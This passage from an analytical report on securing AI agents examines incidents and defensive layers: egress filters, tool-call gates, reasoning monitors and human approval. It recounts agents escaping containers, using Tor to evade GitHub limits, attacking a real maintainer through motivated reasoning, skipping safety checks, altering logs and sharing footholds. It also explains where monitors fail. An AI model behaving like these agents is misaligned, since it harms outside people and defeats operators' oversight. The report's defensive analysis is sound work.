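Most steps of the attack on the maintainer were ordinary web activities, such as searching GitHub, opening an account, proposing a change and leaving a comment. AISI had permitted internet access, so preventing the agent from escaping a sandbox would not have helped. Neither would an allowlist that included all of GitHub.

Mythos 5 used Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. AISI's general security monitoring flagged this on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then, agents had been acting outside the test since 25 July. The monitoring would presumably not have raised this alert if Mythos 5 had used only ordinary connections.

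The simplest effective control would have been to let the agents read from the internet but not write to it. They had internet access to download tools, which rarely requires posting anything. A proxy that allowed only read requests would have stopped the account registrations, the pull request and the comments, regardless of what the agent believed about the maintainer. AISI could also have installed the tools in advance and run the agents offline, as Codex does in the cloud. Either restriction would make the test less realistic, since a human attacker can write to the internet, but a simulated GitHub inside the range would preserve some of that realism.

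A ban on new accounts is narrower, but one of the simulated runs shows that it can work. Mythos 5 couldn't obtain an email address, and an anti-bot test stopped it from registering on GitHub. It concluded that its plan to contribute malicious code couldn't go ahead unless a new opportunity appeared. But in the real incident, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used those instructions. The rule therefore has to cover logging in as well as signing up, for example by accepting only credentials issued for the task. Anthropic's fix for the leak in Cowork works this way.

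AISI could also have held every outgoing message until a reviewer approved it. This might be manageable, because an agent sends far fewer messages to people than commands to its own machine. The reviewer should mainly check the recipient, because content can be deceptive. A comment urging a maintainer to accept a change looks like an ordinary user's opinion unless the reviewer knows that the same agent wrote the change. Reviewing each message separately would miss this connection, but a rule against contacting anyone outside the test would block the comment regardless of its content.

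AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, with tighter internet controls, live monitoring and redesigned tests. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), AISI adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

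### Reasoning that excused the attack

Mythos 5 did not hide its plans, and in one replay it reasoned openly about how to disguise the malicious code. But as in the Hugging Face incident, a monitor would have had to decide whether the target was allowed, and the agent's reasoning about this was badly wrong.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. The most common relied on the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which Mythos 5 often treated as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human developers use Claude. In some answers, models cited dates in 2026 as evidence of a synthetic world, but the year was in fact 2026. In others, they argued that the maintainer had to be part of the exercise because no responsible exercise would involve a stranger.

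In at least one answer, Mythos 5 also noted that the exercise's list of forbidden targets didn't rule out the maintainer. Nobody could have listed every uninvolved person on the internet. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this weakness of blocklists, and a list of permitted targets would have avoided it.

The researchers found these arguments mainly in answers to direct questions, but a preliminary analysis found similar ones in the chain of thought. All of them supported the conclusion that let the agent continue. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Claude models did, and as the task went on, it claimed more often that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as "motivated reasoning", meaning that the goal of finishing the task affects what the model concludes.

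The researchers' explanation fits better than a simpler one, which is that models are trained on so many simulated tasks that they come to expect simulation everywhere. The simpler explanation could account for some of the bad arguments, but not for why Mythos 5 continued attacking in the same circumstances in which it said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. However, the researchers had no access to the training data that could confirm their explanation.

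Such reasoning can mislead a monitor as well as the agent. Anthropic examined a separate incident of its own and found that its monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning justified it. A monitor that relies on agents mentioning harm would also miss many attacks, because only 11 to 57 percent of the replays in which the attack continued, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

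A gate like auto mode's classifier doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, so it would not have received these excuses. It would have received the tool calls that created accounts and sent code to a stranger's project. It would still have needed information about which targets AISI had authorised.

### How well people review commands

The maintainer was an effective check on the agent, but made only one decision, while reviewing code for their own project. People who approve an agent's commands all day seem to do much worse.

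Anthropic tested this with the 1,053 paid testers in its August study. A research vendor gave them coding work in a specially prepared environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with the length of the session.

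This decline looks like approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because there are so many. But about five in six testers who received the dangerous command early also approved it, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the poor results. Some testers may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared what happened to an environment that wasn't theirs. Reducing the number of prompts would not fix either problem.

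The decline itself is also uncertain, because each tester received only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person over many prompts. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when each tester would see the command. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

Other features of the study may have favoured auto mode. Developers might be more careful with their own company's database than testers were with a practice project. The commands were clearly dangerous, and auto mode does considerably worse when the danger depends on what the user has authorised. Anthropic also published no false-positive rate for either side.

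Anthropic sells the alternative to manual approval, and in October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps too. An independent repeat of the study would be valuable. Still, these weaknesses probably can't fully explain a gap as large as 75 percentage points.

Real approvers may face a harder task in one respect, because nobody tried to persuade the testers. In the AISI incident, the agent argued with its reviewer and invented people to support it. An agent that writes the description of its own request could similarly influence the person deciding whether to approve it. The maintainer's refusal shows that a person can resist such pressure, but one case can't show how often people do. A sensible precaution is for the harness to show the exact command and its likely effects separately from the agent's arguments.

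### Single commands and whole plans

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more carefully. If so, a developer could make human approval more effective by asking people to approve fewer, larger decisions.

The tester study is stronger evidence of carelessness than the approval rates, because it included commands that everyone should have refused. The approval rates alone don't establish carelessness. If one command in a hundred were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent of all commands, so a rate of 97 percent is compatible with careful reading.

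People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety. A plan is a draft, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a different design or add a forgotten requirement. Claude may get plans wrong more often than individual commands. Users who ask for a plan may also be more careful, or may have set aside time to read it. Anthropic's experiment tested only commands, so researchers could repeat it with a dangerous step inserted into a plan to find out whether people notice the danger.

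There are still good reasons to expect plans to help. A plan states its purpose in ordinary language, while even programmers can find a command hard to interpret. Most people would object to a plan to pressure an unrelated maintainer under several false names, but they might approve the individual web requests used to carry it out.

A plan only helps if the agent has to follow it. Mythos 5 turned to the maintainer after failing to find another way in, so a plan that AISI approved at the start would probably not have included the attack. The harness would have had to ask a person for approval again when the agent departed from the plan. CaMeL's interpreter enforces its plan strictly, but this prevents the agent from completing a considerable number of tasks.

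Asking too often also leads people to turn the questions off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. In total, 62 percent of users had either turned off permission checks at some point or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which let those commands run without a person approving each one.

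Automatic controls could instead handle routine actions and ask a person about the exceptions. In an incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do next. The user had one easily understood choice to make, just when the agent had departed from the original task.

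Such questions could be fairly rare. At the software company Gusto, auto mode has blocked an action in about 10 percent of sessions since mid-May. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but does not report how many of the blocks were correct.

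## What the cases share and how the layers should be combined

The table shows how six layers handle eight ways out that appeared in the cases. "Stops" means a correctly written rule blocks the action every time. "May notice" means a person or a model has to judge the action correctly. The table assumes each layer is in its ordinary form, so the egress filter checks only domain names and the gate reviews only tool calls.

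| Way out | Egress filter | File limits | Information flow control | Tool-call gate | Reasoning monitor | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unapproved address | Stops | Misses | Stops | May notice | May notice | May notice |
| Approved address, wrong account | Misses | Misses | Stops | May notice | May notice | May notice |
| Link in an answer | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May notice | Misses |
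| Forbidden file | Misses | Stops | Misses | May notice | May notice | May notice |
| Shared service | Misses | Misses | Misses | May notice | May notice | May notice |
| Hidden bits | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May notice | Misses |
| Persuaded person | Misses | Misses | Misses | May notice | May notice | May notice |
| Harmful intention without a suspicious act | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses | May notice | Misses |

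Egress filters, file limits and information flow control are fixed rules. They work reliably against things a developer can name in advance, such as an address, a folder or a list of permitted readers, but hardly at all against anything else. Gates, monitors and human approvers cover more of the cases in the table, but never with certainty.

In six of the eight rows, the agent uses something that somebody has allowed, and only one of those six has a "stops" entry. Most of the serious cases were like this. Files left Cowork through Anthropic's upload service, Copilot's data left through a Microsoft service, OpenAI's agents got out through a package mirror, and Mythos 5 reached the maintainer through GitHub.

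A developer can stop some of what the controls miss by narrowing what they allow. Cowork's second proxy and OpenAI's link check do this, and a proxy that gave agents read-only access to GitHub would too.

The table slightly understates what information flow control can do. Information flow control may let an agent read a sensitive file, but it restricts where the contents can go next. It can also stop some hidden messages, because a report that draws on a secret inherits the secret's label even if the text looks harmless. It can't stop leaks through timing or the choice of web page, or leaks from a server that an attacker controls.

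The table overstates what reasoning monitors can catch when it says they "may notice" all eight ways data can get out. A monitor has no reasoning to read when a package's own install script steals a file, or when the model answers without writing out its reasoning. It may also raise the alarm only after the data has gone.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

Two layers that each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions will together miss 1 percent (10 percent of 10 percent) only if their mistakes are independent, meaning that a dangerous action that gets past one layer is no more likely than any other to get past the second.

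Anthropic's study of paid testers makes it possible to check this, because Anthropic published how often the testers and auto mode disagreed about the same 1,053 dangerous commands. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that people approved, and people blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The other figures follow from the totals:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
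| People missed | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the mistakes had been independent, the number that both missed would have been about

1,053 × (910 / 1,053) × (116 / 1,053) ≈ 100.

The actual number was 110. The ten extra misses greatly reduce the value of the human reviewer. If the misses were independent, people would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, but they caught only 6. Adding human review to auto mode would therefore have lowered the miss rate only from 11.0 to 10.4 percent, while adding auto mode to human review would have lowered it from 86.4 to 10.4 percent.

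So few catches would be unlikely if the mistakes were independent. But Anthropic did not report how many different commands the testers received. If there were only a few, a single command that both people and auto mode misjudged could account for much of the overlap.

In general, if one layer misses a share *a* of dangerous actions and another misses a share *b*, the share that both miss lies between

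max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*).

The upper limit applies because the two layers can't jointly miss more than the better one misses alone. The lower limit rises above zero only when the miss rates add up to more than 100 percent, since some overlap is then unavoidable. In Anthropic's study, joint misses could have ranged from 0 to 116, so 110 is close to the worst possible result.

If two layers each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions, their joint miss rate can be anywhere from 0 to 10 percent. A third layer with the same miss rate doesn't lower that upper limit, even though multiplying the three rates gives 0.1 percent. Suppose nine in ten dangerous actions are obvious and the tenth looks as if the user had authorised it. In the worst case, all three layers could catch every obvious action and miss every authorised-looking one, so using all three would be no safer than using one.

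A developer considering another layer therefore needs to know how many of the existing layers' misses the new one would catch, which can't be determined from its overall miss rate.

### Overeager acts can get past both a gate and a monitor

Anthropic describes its gate as "orthogonal" to reasoning monitoring. This is a good argument for combining the two when the agent is misaligned, because they then look for different evidence.

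It is weaker for overeager agents. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked for a deployment, the deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent reran the command with an option that skipped the check. Its chain of thought would probably describe this as a way past an obstacle, which sounds like normal troubleshooting. A gate could take the request for a deployment as consent to skip the check. Both layers have to judge from the same user message whether the user authorised skipping it. Most of the gate's misses that Anthropic examined were errors about consent. The monitor also reads the agent's justification, which may sway its judgement.

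Auto mode's gate missed 17 percent of real overeager actions in Anthropic's March test. Suppose a reasoning monitor missed 30 percent of the same actions. The two together would miss about 5 percent if their errors were independent, but the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 17 percent depending on how much the errors overlap. Anthropic has not published a combined miss rate. For these actions, a better second layer would not have to interpret the user's message. An example is a rule that no deployment may skip the check.

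### Few permitted paths

These results favour starting with the boundary and using judgement for what remains. An organisation should decide what the agent needs to reach before choosing controls. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave similar advice in August 2026, after several incidents involving AI agents. It told organisations to assess how much autonomy a system needs. For higher-risk systems, it recommended blocking network connections by default and permitting the necessary ones through allowlists or "service-aware proxies" (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

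A proxy that understands the service is the better choice when strangers can also have accounts on that service, because the proxy can check the account and the type of request. A plain allowlist is enough for a server that only the organisation controls and that can't forward requests elsewhere.

In October, the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the country's civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published similar advice in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It covers the training and testing of highly capable agents, which the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. They recommend a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any remaining network access. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, this is the federal government's most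 detailed guidance on securing AI test sandboxes, but companies don't have to follow it.

### Shared services as part of the boundary

An agent's boundary includes every service that both it and other programs can reach. For each service, a designer should ask whether the agent can write to it, whether anyone else can read what the agent wrote, and whether the service can connect to other systems. For OpenAI's package mirror, the answer to all three was yes. A read-only copy of the necessary packages, with no internet connection, would have posed a much smaller risk.

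NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that organisations, where possible, build infrastructure for a single run and then destroy it. This removes any notes an agent left for later agents. Agents running at the same time could still communicate, so the agencies also advise limiting them to intended channels and mapping unauthorised ones. The NCSC recommends separating the place where an agent runs its commands from the supporting services and from the servers that run the model. An agent that takes over its own machine would still have to get past another barrier to reach those services or servers.

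### Importing and exporting data

Defence and intelligence organisations have long had to move data between networks they trust to different degrees. The NCSC's original advice had one pattern for importing data safely and another for exporting it. OPSWAT, a security company, notes that import controls mainly protect the more trusted network from hostile files, while export controls mainly protect its secrets.

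The import pattern turns a complicated file into a simpler one and verifies the simple version before letting it in, because a detector can miss an attack it doesn't recognise. *Secure UK government networks & systems*, a vendor's brochure, makes this criticism of antivirus programs and of sandboxes that test suspicious files.

The NCSC is now replacing both patterns. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* describes the new approach as a pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves between zones of trust. NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) stresses that this is more than a single appliance between two networks. The approach assumes attackers who can exploit unknown flaws and chain several attacks together, which fairly describes the agents in OpenAI's July test.

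Converting a document to plain text removes any program inside it, but not a prompt injection, which is itself plain text. The pipeline therefore has to simplify the data further before an AI agent reads it. If an agent needs a supplier's price, the pipeline could extract it from the supplier's email and pass on only a number within a set range. The number might be false, but it couldn't contain instructions for the agent.

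Export rules for classified networks also suggest a useful design. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC, 2026) requires a trustworthy source, either a person or an approved service, to review, authorise and digitally sign data before it leaves a SECRET or TOP SECRET system. An agent's operator could similarly put a release service outside the sandbox to check and sign the agent's finished work, with a gateway that sends out only signed files. An agent that gained full control of its sandbox still couldn't send out anything the service hadn't signed.

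A release service may still sign a report that contains a hidden message. GCSB, New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, notes that highly formatted text is less likely to contain hidden data and is easier to scan automatically. This is another reason to use fixed formats where they are adequate.

### Fixed rules before judgement

When an agent attempts an action, fixed rules should apply first, and the gate should review the action only if the rules allow it. Persuasion can't create an exception to a fixed rule, and each action the rules block is one fewer for the gate to misjudge.

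Two incidents at Anthropic show where fixed rules would help, since they don't require a model to work out what the user meant. In one, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the account. In the other, Claude tried to kill processes on about two thousand pods (small groups of containers) and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Auto mode blocked both. But the cloud account's own permissions could have blocked the administrator role, and a limit on how many jobs one session may delete could have stopped most of the deletions.

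Users can't override auto mode's "hard denies", but according to Anthropic the classifier applies them, so a model still has to detect that a command would send secrets out. If it doesn't, the command may run. An egress filter is a useful backup because it doesn't depend on that detection.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, published in May 2026, six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States recommend constraints that agents cannot override. They also advise that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise an overeager agent could skip approval for actions it had misjudged.

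### A gate and a monitor with different evidence

The gate should receive the user's request, the exact action and any facts that a trusted program can supply, such as whether a repository is public. It should not receive the agent's explanations, and it has to decide before the action runs.

The reasoning monitor should receive the chain of thought, the tool results and the whole sequence of actions. It can take longer, since it is mainly meant to find plans that develop over many steps. But the system should wait for the monitor too before taking an action that can't be undone.

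ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend monitoring agents' internal reasoning as well as their outputs, and flagging differences between what agents say they intend and what they do. If an agent's reasoning mentions only downloading documentation but the network log shows two gigabytes going out, the mismatch deserves investigation even if the destination is on the allowlist.

Either layer should be able to stop an action, but the monitor should not be able to reverse a block by the gate. If it could, the agent's excuses would influence the gate's decisions after all.

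### Logs that agents cannot change

Some agents altered their own records in July, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. Those logs made it possible to reconstruct what the agents had done.

The six agencies recommend isolating agents in environments where they have no write access to logs. In one case they describe, an organisation gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and it does both. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might find only an attempt to help with maintenance. If the agent could add log entries but not delete them, the cleanup would fail.

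### Alarms that can stop a run

In June, OpenAI's responders discovered the agents' message board but let the test continue. An alarm therefore needs a rule for what happens next and a person or program with the authority to enforce it.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend deciding in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, automating the enforcement, and practising with drills. They define a control incident as one in which agents, without instruction, take significant actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. The June discovery would almost certainly have met that definition. They also advise verifying and strengthening containment before agents resume work. OpenAI's quick restart in July fell short of this advice.

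The definition excludes actions that result from prompt injection, because the agencies count those as instructed. This makes sense for statistics but would be a poor rule for responders, who often won't know why an agent is misbehaving when they are first alerted. They should stop the agent first and classify the incident later. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its connection to the model as well as to the network.

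Automatic pauses are practical only if false alarms are rare. If a company runs 50,000 agents a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, staff have to examine about five false alarms a day. At one in 100, they have to examine about 500 and will soon stop taking them seriously. A company could pause runs automatically for a few unmistakable signs, such as an agent using a decoy password that no real task requires, and send weaker signs to a person.

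### When to ask a person

The results from the paid testers are a strong argument against asking people to approve a stream of commands, but not against asking them about rare, high-stakes changes. A database administrator who gets one request a week to delete a table is in a different position from a tester clicking through routine prompts. Anthropic's study did not measure how well people handle rare requests like this.

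People may also have information that no automated layer has. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, someone who knew that certain files belonged to another team could have caught some of the actions that broke unstated rules. Human review is most valuable here because the person and the gate use different information.

The six agencies recommend human approval where a mistake would have serious consequences, and list system resets, deletion of critical records and "network egress" (outgoing connections) as examples. If a coding agent followed this literally, it would have to ask before every package download, and users would soon approve the requests without reading them. It would be better to ask only about a new destination or an unusual upload. The request should include the exact command, its effects, whether the action is reversible, and what the user originally asked for.

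### Keeping small secrets away

Since even a very slow leak can carry a password or an encryption key, such secrets belong where the agent cannot read them.

The NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and, where possible, credentials that expire quickly. Separate identities would have made OpenAI's mirror, where many agents shared one login, easier to defend. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but in July the mirror issued agents access tokens that lasted a year.

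However, expiry offers little protection if agents obtain the key that creates the credentials, as they did on 19 July. OpenAI notes that they therefore did not need to maintain a hidden foothold in the system. Organisations should move such keys into separate hardware before any other secrets, and strictly limit who can ask the hardware to sign.

Access should also change with the task. NCSC's *Reducing data exfiltration by malicious insiders* recommends making it easy for administrators to adjust employees' access as their roles change. An agent's role may change several times an hour, so the harness has to grant and remove access automatically, within limits a person has set.

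### What the arrangement costs

The full arrangement is expensive, and most users don't need all of it. A developer who wants an agent to repair tests on a laptop can get much of the benefit from a sandbox, a short allowlist, masked credentials and a gate. A company testing whether unreleased models can attack software needs every layer, with staff on call at all hours. The NCSC recommends examining what could go wrong with the agent's tools, networks and services before choosing additional controls.

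Labor can cost more than computing. Anthropic says that auto mode's classifier uses a small number of extra tokens for each tool call, and the company has stopped charging most individual and team subscribers for them, though reading every chain of thought costs more. People have to write rules, test them and change them when a service changes. That work grows with every service the agent can reach, which is another reason to permit few paths.

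More layers also block more harmless work. If two layers block shares *f* and *g* of harmless actions, and either can stop an action, the combined share lies between

max(*f*, *g*) and *f* + *g*.

Two layers that each wrongly block 0.4 percent of harmless actions would together interrupt between 4 and 8 of every 1,000. If the layers tend to make the same mistakes, the second adds few interruptions but also catches few additional dangers. If their mistakes differ, the second may catch much more, but it also adds more interruptions. A developer should accept those interruptions for irreversible actions and avoid them for actions that are easy to undo.

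The six agencies are more cautious, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices mature. Following this advice strictly would rule out much of what companies now do with coding agents, since private source code is sensitive. Companies might lose considerable benefits as a result. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode at its team and enterprise customers complete about 25 percent more pull requests than other users, although people who choose auto mode may have already been more productive.

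Reversibility seems a better guide than sensitivity alone to how much freedom an agent should have. An agent can safely work quite freely on a copy of a private codebase if it cannot send the code out and a person reviews the result. It should have far less freedom on a live customer database, even for a task that looks routine.

### Agents that find unknown flaws

Every fixed rule depends on software that may have flaws. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities and misconfigurations frequently. This weakens the case for relying on the boundary, because a "stops" entry in the table is accurate only while the program enforcing the rule works correctly.

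OpenAI concludes that organisations need several independent controls for each security objective, because agents would then have to get around all of them simultaneously. But agents can defeat the controls one at a time if they can keep their progress. In July they defeated one control, shared what they had learned and moved on to the next.

Suppose agents have a 10 percent chance each day of breaking each of two independent barriers. If a broken barrier stays broken, they will get through both, one after the other, in about 10 + 10 = 20 days on average. If the operator restores everything each night and the agents remember nothing, they have to break both on the same day. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so it takes 100 days on average.

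Rebuilding therefore helps much less if the agents keep what they have learned, as they did when OpenAI rebuilt its mirror. An operator also has to repair the flaw that allowed each breach and find out what the agents left behind. Detecting the first breach is particularly valuable because it gives responders time to act while the second barrier still holds.

The barriers should also differ in kind. Two filters that run the same software can fail because of the same flaw. A network filter on separate equipment doesn't depend on the security of the agent's machine, so it can keep working even after the agent takes over that machine.

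Some of the flaws that agents exploit are already known. On 19 July, some agents escaped from a container through a publicly known weakness in the Linux kernel. Updating the kernel promptly would have removed that route, and it is much cheaper than adding another layer of monitoring.

Operators can use agents to search for the remaining weaknesses before others find them, as OpenAI plans to do continuously. But an agent capable of testing the boundary may also be able to escape through it. NIST, NSA and CISA therefore recommend testing controls with both people and AI before relying on them, and using AI only where an agent that exceeds its instructions could not harm critical systems.
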